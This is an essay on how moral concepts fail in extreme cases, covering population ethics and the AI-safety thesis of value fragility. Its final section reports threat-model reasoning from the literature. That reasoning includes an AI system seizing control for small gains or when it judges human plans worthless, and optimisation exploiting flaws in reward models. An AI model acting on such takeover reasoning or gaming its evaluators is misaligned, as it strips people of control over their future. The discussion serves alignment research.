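Alexander claims that one person's intuitions try to follow several moral theories at once, which he finds more troubling than different people each following a different theory. In extreme cases the theories conflict, so every answer seems wrong. For example, utilitarianism works well while creating and destroying people is difficult. If it became easy, the theory would split into versions that favour either vast populations or none at all, and Alexander finds both awful.

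Someone who accepted both Anna's and Ben's standards would be in this position. When life has 4 units of each attribute, many changes improve it by both standards. Once the total reaches 10, every change that raises Anna's score lowers Ben's, so any change makes life worse by one standard or the other.

A reader of Alexander's essay replied that a person with no real moral system should react to such outcomes with indifference, not disgust. Another reader answered that immediate reactions differ from the judgements people accept after reflection. Someone may be more upset by the killing of a cute animal than an ugly one, but decide that cuteness shouldn't count. People can therefore have strong, conflicting reactions even if reflection never produces a verdict. The second reader added that a person's verdict might depend on something as irrelevant as mood, and that it would then be odd to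 call it their real view.

The second reader is right that disgust does not prove that a question has an answer, but people can also feel torn about a question that does have one. Parents who move abroad for their child's medical treatment may miss their old home badly and still be certain that they chose correctly. Alexander needs the stronger claim that some conflicts would remain unresolved however long a person thought about them, and feeling torn is only weak evidence for that.

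### Error and indeterminacy

The metaphor of tails coming apart combines the claim that a measured quantity can diverge from a definite goal with the claim that a concept may never have determined an answer for the case in question.

If a coach uses grip strength to estimate arm strength, the estimate will be wrong for some athletes, and testing their arms will show by how much. In M = G + X, X is this kind of error, and the equation assumes that every outcome has a true value of G. But suppose the coach asks which of two athletes is stronger overall, when one has the better grip and the other has the better arms. No further test will settle that. Likewise, Anna and Ben could know everything about Finland and Costa Rica and still disagree about which is happier. In these cases, several versions of G fit all the examples from which people learned words like "stronger" and "happier", so X has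 no definite value until we choose a version.

Better measurement or lighter optimisation can reduce the harm from error. When a concept is indeterminate, though, more information about the outcome may not help, and someone has to decide what the concept should mean. It would also be misleading to say that Anna's ideal life shows her proxy failing, since the proxy fails only by Ben's standard.

Clarifying the question is sometimes enough to settle a disagreement. Helliwell and colleagues note that "happiness" can refer to an emotion or to a judgement about one's life, and that survey respondents seem to understand the difference. Moral disagreements are harder to settle this way. We could say that an act is right in a utilitarian sense and wrong in a religious sense, but we would still have to decide whether to do it.

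An unsettled concept of happiness can still rule out many outcomes. If one life has more satisfaction and more positive emotion than another, it is happier on any weighting that gives some weight to each. When the two have a correlation of 0.9, one life is higher on both in 86 per cent of random pairs. Optimisation that left people with less of both would do net harm on all of these weightings.

The lack of an answer also doesn't mean that two options are equally good. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that someone may be unable to compare A with B, or B with C, and yet be sure that A is better than C. Suppose neither Finland nor Costa Rica is happier than the other, and Finns then become slightly more satisfied and cheerful. Finland is now happier than it was, but we may still be unable to say that it is happier than Costa Rica. If the two had been equally happy before, Finland would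 now be happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander wonders in passing whether all this merely reinvents the work of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine held that rival theories can fit the same observations, so the evidence *underdetermines* the choice between them. He made a stronger claim about language: rival translations can fit everything speakers say, and no further fact makes one of them correct. In his best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and either translation could fit everything the speakers say if the linguist adjusts the translations of other words.

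If the evidence merely underdetermines the right moral theory, there is a right answer and people can be in error about it. Alexander suspects that extreme cases may have no right answer, which would make them indeterminate. Quine's rival translations are an imperfect comparison, because they agree with everything the speakers would ever say, while Anna and Ben give different answers as soon as someone mentions Finland and Costa Rica. Their disagreement is more like fitting two curves through the same few points. A new point would normally show which curve is better, but Anna and Ben disagree about where the new point belongs.

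### If morality does not depend on our conception of it

Alexander says that the problem arises only for ethical subjectivists, who think that morality has something to do with our conception of it. For them, if that conception comes from familiar examples and the examples leave extreme cases open, nothing else can decide those cases. Alexander thinks that an ethical naturalist, who believes that moral facts are part of the natural world, should "just do the thing that's actually ethical". Anyone who thinks that moral truths do not depend on what people believe (a moral realist) can give the same answer.

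The word "water" shows how examples could fix an answer that nobody knew. People learned the word from rivers, rain and wells, long before anyone had heard of hydrogen or oxygen. On a common philosophical view, it referred to whatever substance those examples contained, so people could be wrong about whether an unfamiliar liquid was water, however confident they were. If "right" works like this, the utilitarian and the religious believer cannot both be correct about the universe of euphoric tissue, and there is again a definite goal and a possibly large error.

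Someone can accept realism without knowing which theory is correct. Several theories fit the familiar cases about equally well, and philosophers have no agreed test for rightness comparable to a chemist's test of a liquid. A realist may therefore be just as unsure as a subjectivist about what to do in an extreme case, but the realist has a reason to keep looking for evidence, whereas the subjectivist may have to accept that there is nothing to find.

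Readers of Alexander's essay proposed ways to act without settling the disagreement. One suggested taking all the moral theories that agree on familiar cases, scaling them so that their scores match on those cases, and choosing the option whose lowest score under any theory is highest. Anna and Ben would settle on 5 units of each attribute, which both score at 5. This works because their scales are already comparable, but theories that agree only roughly on familiar cases could be matched in more than one way, and how they are matched might affect the result.

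Another reader preferred to keep the world within the range where moral judgement works and to extend that range gradually. A third reader thought technology was making this harder. This reader believed that conventional morality still serves well for work, friends and community but is unsuited to questions such as factory farming, which hardly anyone had to face a few centuries ago.

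## Judging very large populations

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Two of its rules always agree when the number of people is fixed but can give opposite answers when it varies, which makes them an unusually exact counterpart to Alexander's diverging train lines.

### Total and average well-being

Suppose we can put a number on how well each person's life goes. Zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, positive numbers are lives worth living, and negative numbers are lives worse than nothing. On the *total view*, the better outcome is the one with more well-being altogether. On the *average view*, it is the one with more well-being per person. For a population of n people,

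total = n × average.

If two outcomes have the same number of people, the one with the higher total wellbeing also has the higher average. If officials' choices never affected the number of people, no one could tell from their decisions whether they were maximising the total or the average.

Suppose one population has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100, and another has 10 trillion people, each at 0.2. The second is better on the total view, because its total well-being is 2 trillion and the first's is 1 trillion. The first is far better on the average view.

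The philosopher Derek Parfit made this kind of case famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, for any population of at least 10 billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. The people in the larger population might work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to piped music, with just enough pleasure to make life better than nothing.

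### The mere addition argument

Parfit also found a way to derive the conclusion without assuming the total view, so rejecting that view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a tighter version of this argument, which works with the two populations above if we add a third between them.

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
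| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, and 9.99 trillion more at 0.05 | 1.51 trillion | 0.15 |
| Z | The same 10 trillion as in A+, all at 0.2 | 2 trillion | 0.2 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains a point and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same people, more well-being and no inequality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

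In Parfit's original argument, the first 10 billion people stay at 100 when the others are added, and Parfit claims only that A+ is *not worse* than A. But A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, just as neither Finland nor Costa Rica has to be the happier country. Huemer adds the one-point gain to rule out this possibility.

In the second step, the original 10 billion people lose almost everything, 100.8 points each, so that the rest can gain 0.15 each. But the number of people does not change, so the step is an improvement under both the total and average views. Someone who holds the average view has to object to the first step instead, even though it benefits everyone in A and harms nobody.

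A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Huemer replies that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could be drained of money, because they will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they had at the start.

### What other rules imply

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but has results many people find worse. If there are again 10 billion people at 100, adding 1 billion people at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding 10 billion people at 50 lowers it to 75. On the average view, it is therefore better to create a billion people whose lives are worse than nothing than 10 billion whose lives are good. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this kind of result the *sadistic conclusion*.

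Parfit imagined a hell whose rulers would torture any new children slightly less than they torture everyone else. Having children would raise average wellbeing, so people there should have them if the goal is to maximise that average. Parfit also pointed out that the average covers everyone who has ever lived, so whether to have a child would depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

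The average view still shares some of what is repugnant about Parfit's case. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at an average of −1. Adding 1 billion people at 100 would raise the overall average to 0, but adding 1 trillion people at 0.2 would raise it to 0.09, so the average view favours the trillion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that this problem arises for the average view and for other views that supposedly avoid the conclusion.

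Compromise rules share some of these faults. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described a rule that multiplies average well-being by a number that grows more and more slowly with population size. In one version, each extra person adds 10 per cent less to this number than the one before. Arrhenius applies this version to a population of one person with a well-being of 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the rule ranks adding one person with negative well-being above adding two with positive well-being.

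Another proposal subtracts a critical level, say 10, from each person's well-being before adding up the total. A life at 0.2 then counts as −9.8, so a huge population of such lives is no longer attractive. But 12 million people at 0.2 would count as about −118 million, which is worse than the −110 million for a million people in torment at −100.

### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius went on to prove that failures like these are unavoidable. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, sets out five conditions that each look hard to deny. Roughly, they are:

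- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
- Taking slightly from one well-off person does not make things worse if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
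- There is some number of bad lives that it is never better to add than lives worth living, however many of the latter there are.
- Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of horrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. This is true even of rules that nobody has thought of yet, provided that two assumptions hold. The first is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The second is that one can get from any level of well-being to any other in a series of slight steps. The total view violates the fifth condition, and the average and critical-level views violate the fourth.

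Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears conclude in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that anyone who finds all five conditions convincing holds beliefs that cannot all be true. The proof does not show which belief is false.

Earlier theorems required a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so a person could escape them by accepting it. That does not work against the 2011 theorem, because its last condition instead rules out the harsher *very repugnant conclusion*, in which the larger population also contains people who suffer terribly. On the total view, 10 billion people at −100 together with 11 trillion at 0.2 are better than 10 billion at 100.

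Giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not help. If each point of suffering counts three times as much as a point of happiness, the number of barely worthwhile lives needed rises from just over 10 trillion to just over 20 trillion. A more radical view is that happiness never makes up for another person's suffering. Simon Knutsson disputes the claim that population ethics has no satisfactory theory, and he traces the disagreement partly to whether a theory must allow such compensation. A theory that rules it out has to reject the second condition, because it implies that making one person's agony slightly milder outweighs any gain to people who are already happy.

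### What people say when asked

Philosophers' reactions to these cases may not be typical. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with a total of 5,776 people, nearly all in the United States.

In one of them, 789 participants compared civilisations that differed only in size. One group considered happy civilisations, another unhappy ones, and both then considered neutral ones. The researchers told participants that crowding out resources was not an issue and that several Earth-like planets were available. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 no preference and 7 a strong preference for the larger.

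| Comparison | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants wanted more happy people when the numbers were small, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. This fits neither the total view, on which the larger happy civilisation is always better, nor the average view, on which the two are equally good. Ratings for neutral civilisations fell almost as steeply, so most of the change probably reflects a general dislike of big populations. Some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments despite the instructions.

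Another experiment kept total happiness equal and varied the average. Of its 825 participants, 427 considered happy civilisations and clearly favoured 4,000 people at +60 over 6,000 people at +40, with a mean rating of 2.35 on a similar scale. The others considered unhappy civilisations and favoured 6,000 people at −40 over 4,000 at −60 about as strongly. Only 47 per cent of all participants recognised that the totals were the same, but those who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly still favoured the higher average.

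The cases closest to Parfit's compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 with much larger populations at lower levels. The researchers told some of the 213 participants who judged these cases to follow their first reaction, and the others to think long and hard. A rating below 4 means the participant favoured the 1,000 very happy people.

| Alternative to 1,000 people at +100 | First reaction | After reflection |
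|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Lowering the larger population's well-being from 90 to 50 changed participants' first reactions by about two points, while making that population 10,000 times as large changed them by only a fifth of a point. Reflection shifted their answers towards the total view, but they still did not prefer a billion people at +50 to a thousand at +100.

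Caviola and colleagues suspect that people set a minimum acceptable level of average welfare, and that adding more people cannot make up for falling below it. They did not test populations whose lives are barely worth living, but they expect that people would also reject the repugnant conclusion.

People respond weakly to numbers in other settings too. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which separate groups were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another study, participants preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 900, though this preference for the higher proportion weakened when they reflected.

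Participants' choices also matched the worst implication of the average view. Offered a choice between a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 and one with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, they tended to choose the second, which contains almost twice as much suffering. When researchers asked in general terms whether it is good for such people to come into existence, participants tended to say it is bad. They may have judged each civilisation as a whole, without thinking of the second as the first with more misery added.

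So a single survey answer is poor evidence of what someone believes about populations. The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the work. David Reinstein, who summarised them, called the work a strong start that needs more follow-up before anyone can be confident about general attitudes.

### Whether to trust the principle or the reaction

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion and argues that the reaction against it is unreliable for four reasons. First, people imagine living in each world and prefer the one where they would be happier, which ignores how many others get to live. Second, beyond a certain size, all large numbers feel much the same. Third, small amounts add up to more than people expect. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half 50 times, would be about 18 million miles thick. Fourth, people easily mistake a slightly good life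 for a bad one.

The experiments support parts of this diagnosis. Multiplying a population by 10,000 barely changed people's judgements. Confusion about the happiness scale was also common. Of the 622 people recruited for the experiment on first reactions and reflection, 96 thought that someone at zero would feel *extremely unhappy*, and the researchers excluded them. Readers of Parfit's case could make a similar mistake about lives just above zero.

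Difficulty with huge numbers cannot fully explain the preference for a higher average. The preference was just as strong with 4,000 and 6,000 people as with 4 billion and 6 billion, and it persisted among participants who had worked out the totals. Some people seem to care about the average even when they can grasp the numbers.

Discrediting our reaction to Z leaves us with no direct judgement about it, for or against. Huemer's case for Z therefore has to rest on principles, such as those in the addition argument, that seem right in cases we can judge more easily. On this approach, it is reasonable to extend those principles to trillions of people unless the larger cases differ in some relevant way.

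Huemer sees no reason why extra lives should count for less once there are many. A hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire because money is a means to well-being, but well-being is not a means to itself. Most people also think an additional miserable life is just as bad however many there already are. If only happy lives lost value in this way, their combined value might approach a ceiling while the badness of the unhappy lives kept growing. Creating a million happy people for every slightly unhappy one would then eventually make the world worse. In the experiment on size, participants' preference for more happy people similarly faded with scale, while their preference for fewer unhappy people grew.

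Many philosophers instead treat the repugnant conclusion as a refutation of the total view. If right answers in familiar cases support a principle, a plainly wrong answer in an unfamiliar case should count against it. Huemer accepts that this reasoning is sometimes sound. For example, people can reasonably reject Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, even before they find the mistake.

Those who hold this view need to explain where the principle stops and why. Parfit later suggested that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes things worse even if it brings great net benefits to the people affected. Huemer objects that letting a few people hear Mozart might then matter more than feeding millions. Haydn is also only slightly inferior to Mozart, so it is hard to see why only the loss of Mozart should be impossible to compensate for.

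The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö tries to soften the conclusion instead, arguing that even privileged people today typically have lives only barely worth living. Life in Z would then be much like the life his readers know. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls that premise controversial and argues that Tännsjö makes the wrong comparison, because even if the premise is true, choosing Z would replace lives far better than ours with lives like ours.

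Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Its other properties also matter and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour, so people on either side can accept their position. They also deny that the clash of principles is a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

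Their reasons differ. Some share Huemer's doubts about the intuition, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others think "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning outside a particular theory, which would leave the conclusion ill-defined. Late in life, Parfit also came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

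Someone extending a rule therefore need not reject it because it gives a bad result in an extreme case. That result has to be weighed against the drawbacks of the alternatives, and the theorems show that every alternative has some. Zuber and colleagues add that results in feasible cases may deserve more weight than results in impossible ones, and that theories that give different verdicts on Z may give the same verdict on every choice people actually face.

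Huemer makes a related point about the total view. Suppose average well-being is 100 minus 5 for every billion people alive. Total well-being is then highest with 10 billion people at 50 each, and 19 billion people at 5 each would have less than a fifth as much, so a crowded, miserable world would not be best on the total view. On the average view, however, the smallest possible population would be best. The two views can therefore disagree at ordinary population sizes, and we would still need to choose between them even if we left the extreme case unsettled.

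## What small differences in values cost under strong optimisation

The total and average views agree whenever the number of people stays the same, but a world built to maximise one can be terrible by the standard of the other. Some writers on AI fear that this is the normal case, and that if a very powerful agent had values even slightly different from yours, you would probably find the future it made almost worthless. This thesis is called *value fragility*. If it is true, an AI system's values would have to match human values very closely before people could safely give the system much power.

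### Losing one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued the thesis in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by removing one human value at a time. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not care what they were about, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible.

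Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind would have no reason to object to such a pointless future, because it would judge the future by its own values. It would also not need boredom to succeed. An efficient agent explores until it finds a good option and then mostly sticks to it, whereas people want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

The thesis is narrower than its name suggests. Yudkowsky claims that leaving out any one of several parts of human values would destroy everything of value, but he doesn't claim this about every part. Under the thesis, a good future could still be full of strange beings with aims we could never understand.

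### The same argument between people

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states the thesis that if any two agents' values differ slightly even after each has reflected, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's.

Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) gives an argument for this, which is a version of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. Suppose A's and B's values are correlated across familiar outcomes. A very strong optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, B can infer nothing from an outcome being the best possible by A's values, and should expect it to be about as good as one picked at random. Since nearly every arrangement of matter is worthless to B, B should expect A's ideal future to be worthless too.

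Nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant experiences with no contact with reality, and these are the futures Yudkowsky considers worthless. Two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might still disagree about which experience is the most pleasant, and each would fill the universe with something the other thought second-rate. Taken to its limit, the argument gives you a reason to distrust yourself next week, because reading a book or falling in love might have changed your values slightly. (The "atheism" of the title is a refusal to trust any power but one's own.)

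Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and expects that many people's ideal futures would be far better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future. He is challenging anyone who uses the argument against AI but not against other people. Humans have similar brains and upbringings, but anyone who exempts them from the argument has to show that this similarity is enough to justify the exemption. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues such arguments, lists two replies. The first is that human values may be reasonably similar, perhaps after long reflection. The second is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it does not show that AI is unusually dangerous.

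Carlsmith also points out that people have never relied on identical values to live together. They manage it partly because nobody has unlimited power. One reader of the essay imagined a world in which each person wants plenty of good food and doesn't care whether anyone else starves. None of them could safely put another in charge, but they could all support a system that feeds everyone.

### A fixed budget

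Anna and Ben, the two judges of happiness with opposite 70/30 weights, show how much harm a difference in values can cause. Anna, who favours satisfaction over positive emotion, has 10 units of resources to divide between the two, and each unit produces one unit of either.

If value is proportional to the amount of each good, Anna again spends everything on satisfaction. Ben scores the result at 3, which is 43 per cent of the 7 his own best outcome would score.

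Now suppose that value grows with the square root of the amount. Anna maximises 0.7√s + 0.3√e, where s and e are the amounts of satisfaction and emotion. At her best division, the last bit of resources adds equally to her score whichever good she spends it on, which requires

s/e = (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4.

She therefore buys 8.45 units of satisfaction and 1.55 of emotion. Ben scores this at 1.74, which is 72 per cent of the maximum of 2.41. The same calculation works for other rates of diminishing returns.

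| Value of each good grows as | Units Anna spends on emotion | Ben's share of his maximum |
|---|---|---|
| the amount | 0 | 43% |
| the amount to the power 0.75 | 0.33 | 49% |
| its square root | 1.55 | 72% |
| its fourth root | 2.44 | 89% |

The judges' weights are the same in every row, so how quickly returns diminish matters as much as how far the judges' values differ. If the weights were 51 and 49, Ben would get 96 per cent even if value were proportional to resources.

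A small difference in weights is therefore harmless here, however hard Anna optimises. More generally, if two people's scores never differ by more than ε on any possible outcome, then the first person's favourite outcome is at most 2ε worse than the second's favourite, by the second person's scores. Ruin requires a large disagreement about some outcomes. Slightly different values can be dangerous if they agree closely on everything familiar but disagree strongly elsewhere, or if they have nearly all their parts in common but differ completely on one.

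Yudkowsky's examples are of the second kind, and how much is lost when a part is missing depends on how the parts combine. Suppose Ben values ten goods equally, but Anna allocates the resources and values only nine of them, also equally. If Ben adds up the amounts, he loses nothing, because resources spent on any of the nine are as good to him as resources spent on the tenth. If he adds up their square roots, he gets 95 per cent of his maximum. If he multiplies the amounts together, he gets nothing, because the amount of the tenth good is zero. Consciousness seems to combine with other goods in this last way, since discoveries and friendships that nobody experiences may have no value at all.

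Ben can get a low share of the maximum and still be better off than before. With a budget of 10, Anna's choice is worse for him than an ordinary life, which he scores at 4. If better technology raised the budget to 100, her choice would still give him only 43 per cent of the maximum, but his score would be 30.

### Sharing and trading

Anna and Ben might share control instead. If each controls half of the 10 units, Anna puts 5 into satisfaction and Ben puts 5 into emotion. Both get 71 per cent of their maximum if value is proportional to resources, and 93 per cent if it grows with their square root.

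Trade can add much more when resources differ. Suppose each judge owns five plots of land. Each of Anna's plots can produce one unit of satisfaction or two of emotion, while each of Ben's can produce two of satisfaction or one of emotion. Value is again proportional to the amount. Without a deal, Anna produces satisfaction and Ben produces emotion, although each has land better suited to the other, and each gets 48 per cent of the value they could have had from all ten plots. If they swap land, output doubles and each gets 95 per cent.

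Large gains are also possible when one side is easily satisfied. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on the long-term future, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant, free civilisation and a minority are total utilitarians. Both groups could get nearly everything they want if the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy within reach.

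Division helps Ben because he and Anna value the same two goods. A third judge who cared only about knowledge would get nothing from either of them. Carlsmith makes this point about a future divided among several AI systems. If one makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumb-tacks, people who value none of these are no better off than with a single paperclip maker. Carlsmith still suspects that something good may come from agents with different values having to deal with each other, but has not found a clear account of what it is.

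### What else the thesis assumes

*Value fragility and AI takeover* examines several other assumptions behind the thesis, including that agents will optimise extremely hard. This assumption hardly matters for paperclips, because even a mild preference for paperclips over people produces little that people want. But valuing paperclips is a large departure from human values. Carlsmith contrasts it with an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. The system might behave much as people wanted until strong optimisation led it to act on the differences between its concepts and theirs, and nobody knows how strong that optimisation would have to be.

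The usual picture also assumes that an agent's values give the whole future a single score, and that the agent always wants more and looks ahead without limit. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe full of them, but an agent that wants as many as possible would rate a universe with just one very poorly. An agent that mostly follows rules, or mainly cares about finishing today's task, may have no ideal universe to impose.

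B's view of a random universe also matters. People who care above all about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or bare rock, since neither contains suffering.

Finally, the thesis assumes that A does not care how things go for B. Carlsmith calls such concern "niceness" and thinks that even a little of it could make the thesis false, though the details matter. In the budget example, suppose Anna gives Ben's score 10 per cent of the weight in her decisions and her own score 90 per cent. With square roots, Ben's share rises from 72 to 77 per cent. With value proportional to resources, it stays at 43 per cent, because spending on satisfaction still raises her weighted total more than spending on emotion. She would have to give his score half the weight before she spent anything on emotion. Niceness would help Ben much more if Anna wanted to bring him up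 to a decent level, or if what he wanted took few resources.

Value fragility also affects how an AI system might judge a future run by people. Carlsmith notes that a system able to take over easily might do so for a tiny gain, even if it liked 99 per cent of what people would do. But if takeover is difficult and risky, the system has more reason to try when it expects human plans to be worthless by its own standard. People could weaken that motive by credibly promising to share power or to give the system some of what it values.

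### Learned concepts and human faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong sort of error. Faces are "fragile" in the same way as values, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as someone listing human values might forget boredom. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and more data should make the errors smaller.

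Grace adds that human values span a range. People would probably still disagree after reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Having an AI system with values in this range in charge would be no worse, on average, than having another human in charge. Grace also cannot think of a concrete value system that is very close to human values and disastrous, and asks whether it would be a catastrophe if an AI system valued satisfaction slightly more than joy.

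The comparison with faces is weaker evidence than it seems. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. A closer comparison is the image that a face detector scores highest, which need not look like a face. Similarly, reward models learn from human examples and judge ordinary answers fairly well, but optimisation still finds answers they badly overrate. People can also see at a glance that a face is wrong, but they might not recognise what is wrong with an unfamiliar world. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer Grace point by point and argue that an AI system's values could differ from human values more than people commonly acknowledge.

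The point about a region of human values is harder to dismiss, because it changes the standard that AI has to meet. But the point is less reassuring if value is proportional to resources. Anna's values are well within the human range, and Ben would still lose more than half of what was possible, though he would lose as much to Anna as to a machine that shared her values.

### Values that are not scores

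The AI researcher Alex Turner questions whether an agent maximises its values at all. Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on someone's decisions. A person who values sweets has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for sweets when they are in view or planning to buy some when hungry. If one habit disappeared, the person would still value sweets and would not start pursuing a distorted substitute. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school.

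Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants their mother to judge that they are working hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, so her judgement would have to be right about every plan that child could think of. Similarly, an AI system that cared about making diamonds would avoid plans likely to trick it into overestimating how many it had made, because it could foresee that such plans lead to fewer diamonds.

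This is a good reply to the fear that an agent will seek out the errors in its own values, but it does less to reconcile two agents who want different things. Anna is not fooling herself when she spends the whole budget on satisfaction, and Turner agrees that a superintelligence that cared about paperclips and not about people would be fatal if it optimised the whole future hard. If the account is right, an agent with many values is less likely to sacrifice all but one of them. Whether this holds for a much more capable agent depends on how that agent settles conflicts between its values.

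### How wide the target is

Pluralism about the good suggests a more hopeful answer if it means that many different ways of life are about equally good, because a wide range of futures would then be acceptable. Someone who holds this view might be satisfied with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, nature is thriving and there is hardly any suffering. But pluralism can also mean that several goods are all necessary, as in the multiplied example, and this makes value more fragile.

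In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future might miss most of what was possible. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future could fail this demanding standard and still be far better than the present.

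A common-sense utopia leaves many moral questions open, and it could fall far short of the ideal without its contented inhabitants noticing. People might own conscious digital minds and treat them much worse than necessary. On the total view, the population might be a tiny fraction of the ideal. A society devoted to friendship and achievement would waste most of its resources if only pleasure matters, as would a universe of blissful machines if friendship and achievement matter for their own sake.

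To show how such losses combine, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or 0.03, and the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth 0.64. Only about 0.6 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at that percentile. If we average the factors instead of multiplying them, about 62 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as the new 99.99th percentile.

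The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that handles one moral question well may be more likely to handle others well. If the five factors always took the same value, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, even though the model multiplies the factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model for leaving out futures worse than extinction, since its factors cannot fall below zero. Replying to a similar comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says the series set such futures aside to keep its argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant.

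### Few easily satisfied views

In its other argument, which does not rely on the model, the essay considers the ways value could depend on resources and finds that few of them make a mostly-great future easy to reach.

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A civilisation that settled all the galaxies could still miss most of that value, because the best use of matter and energy is probably far better than most other good uses.

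An upper limit on value doesn't solve this problem if good and bad things have separate, equal limits, even though a modest civilisation could come close to the upper one. If a utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, one star's worth of bad things gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread over all 10²² stars within reach would then fail to be mostly great if only one part in 10²² of it were bad.

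Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a view makes a mostly-great future fairly easy to reach, but they find it implausible for other reasons. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some larger number of happy galaxies, the whole would be only as valuable as extinction, and adding a utopia around one more star would make it mostly great.

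Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion covers only views that can compare every pair of futures, which they call a very substantive assumption. It excludes pluralists who think that a contemplative civilisation and an adventurous one could both be excellent, with neither better than the other nor equally good. For them, there might be several very different futures to which no alternative is better. The survey by Caviola and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that most people's values are proportional to resources, since participants' preference for more happy people weakened as the numbers grew. Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that people are bad at imagining large numbers.

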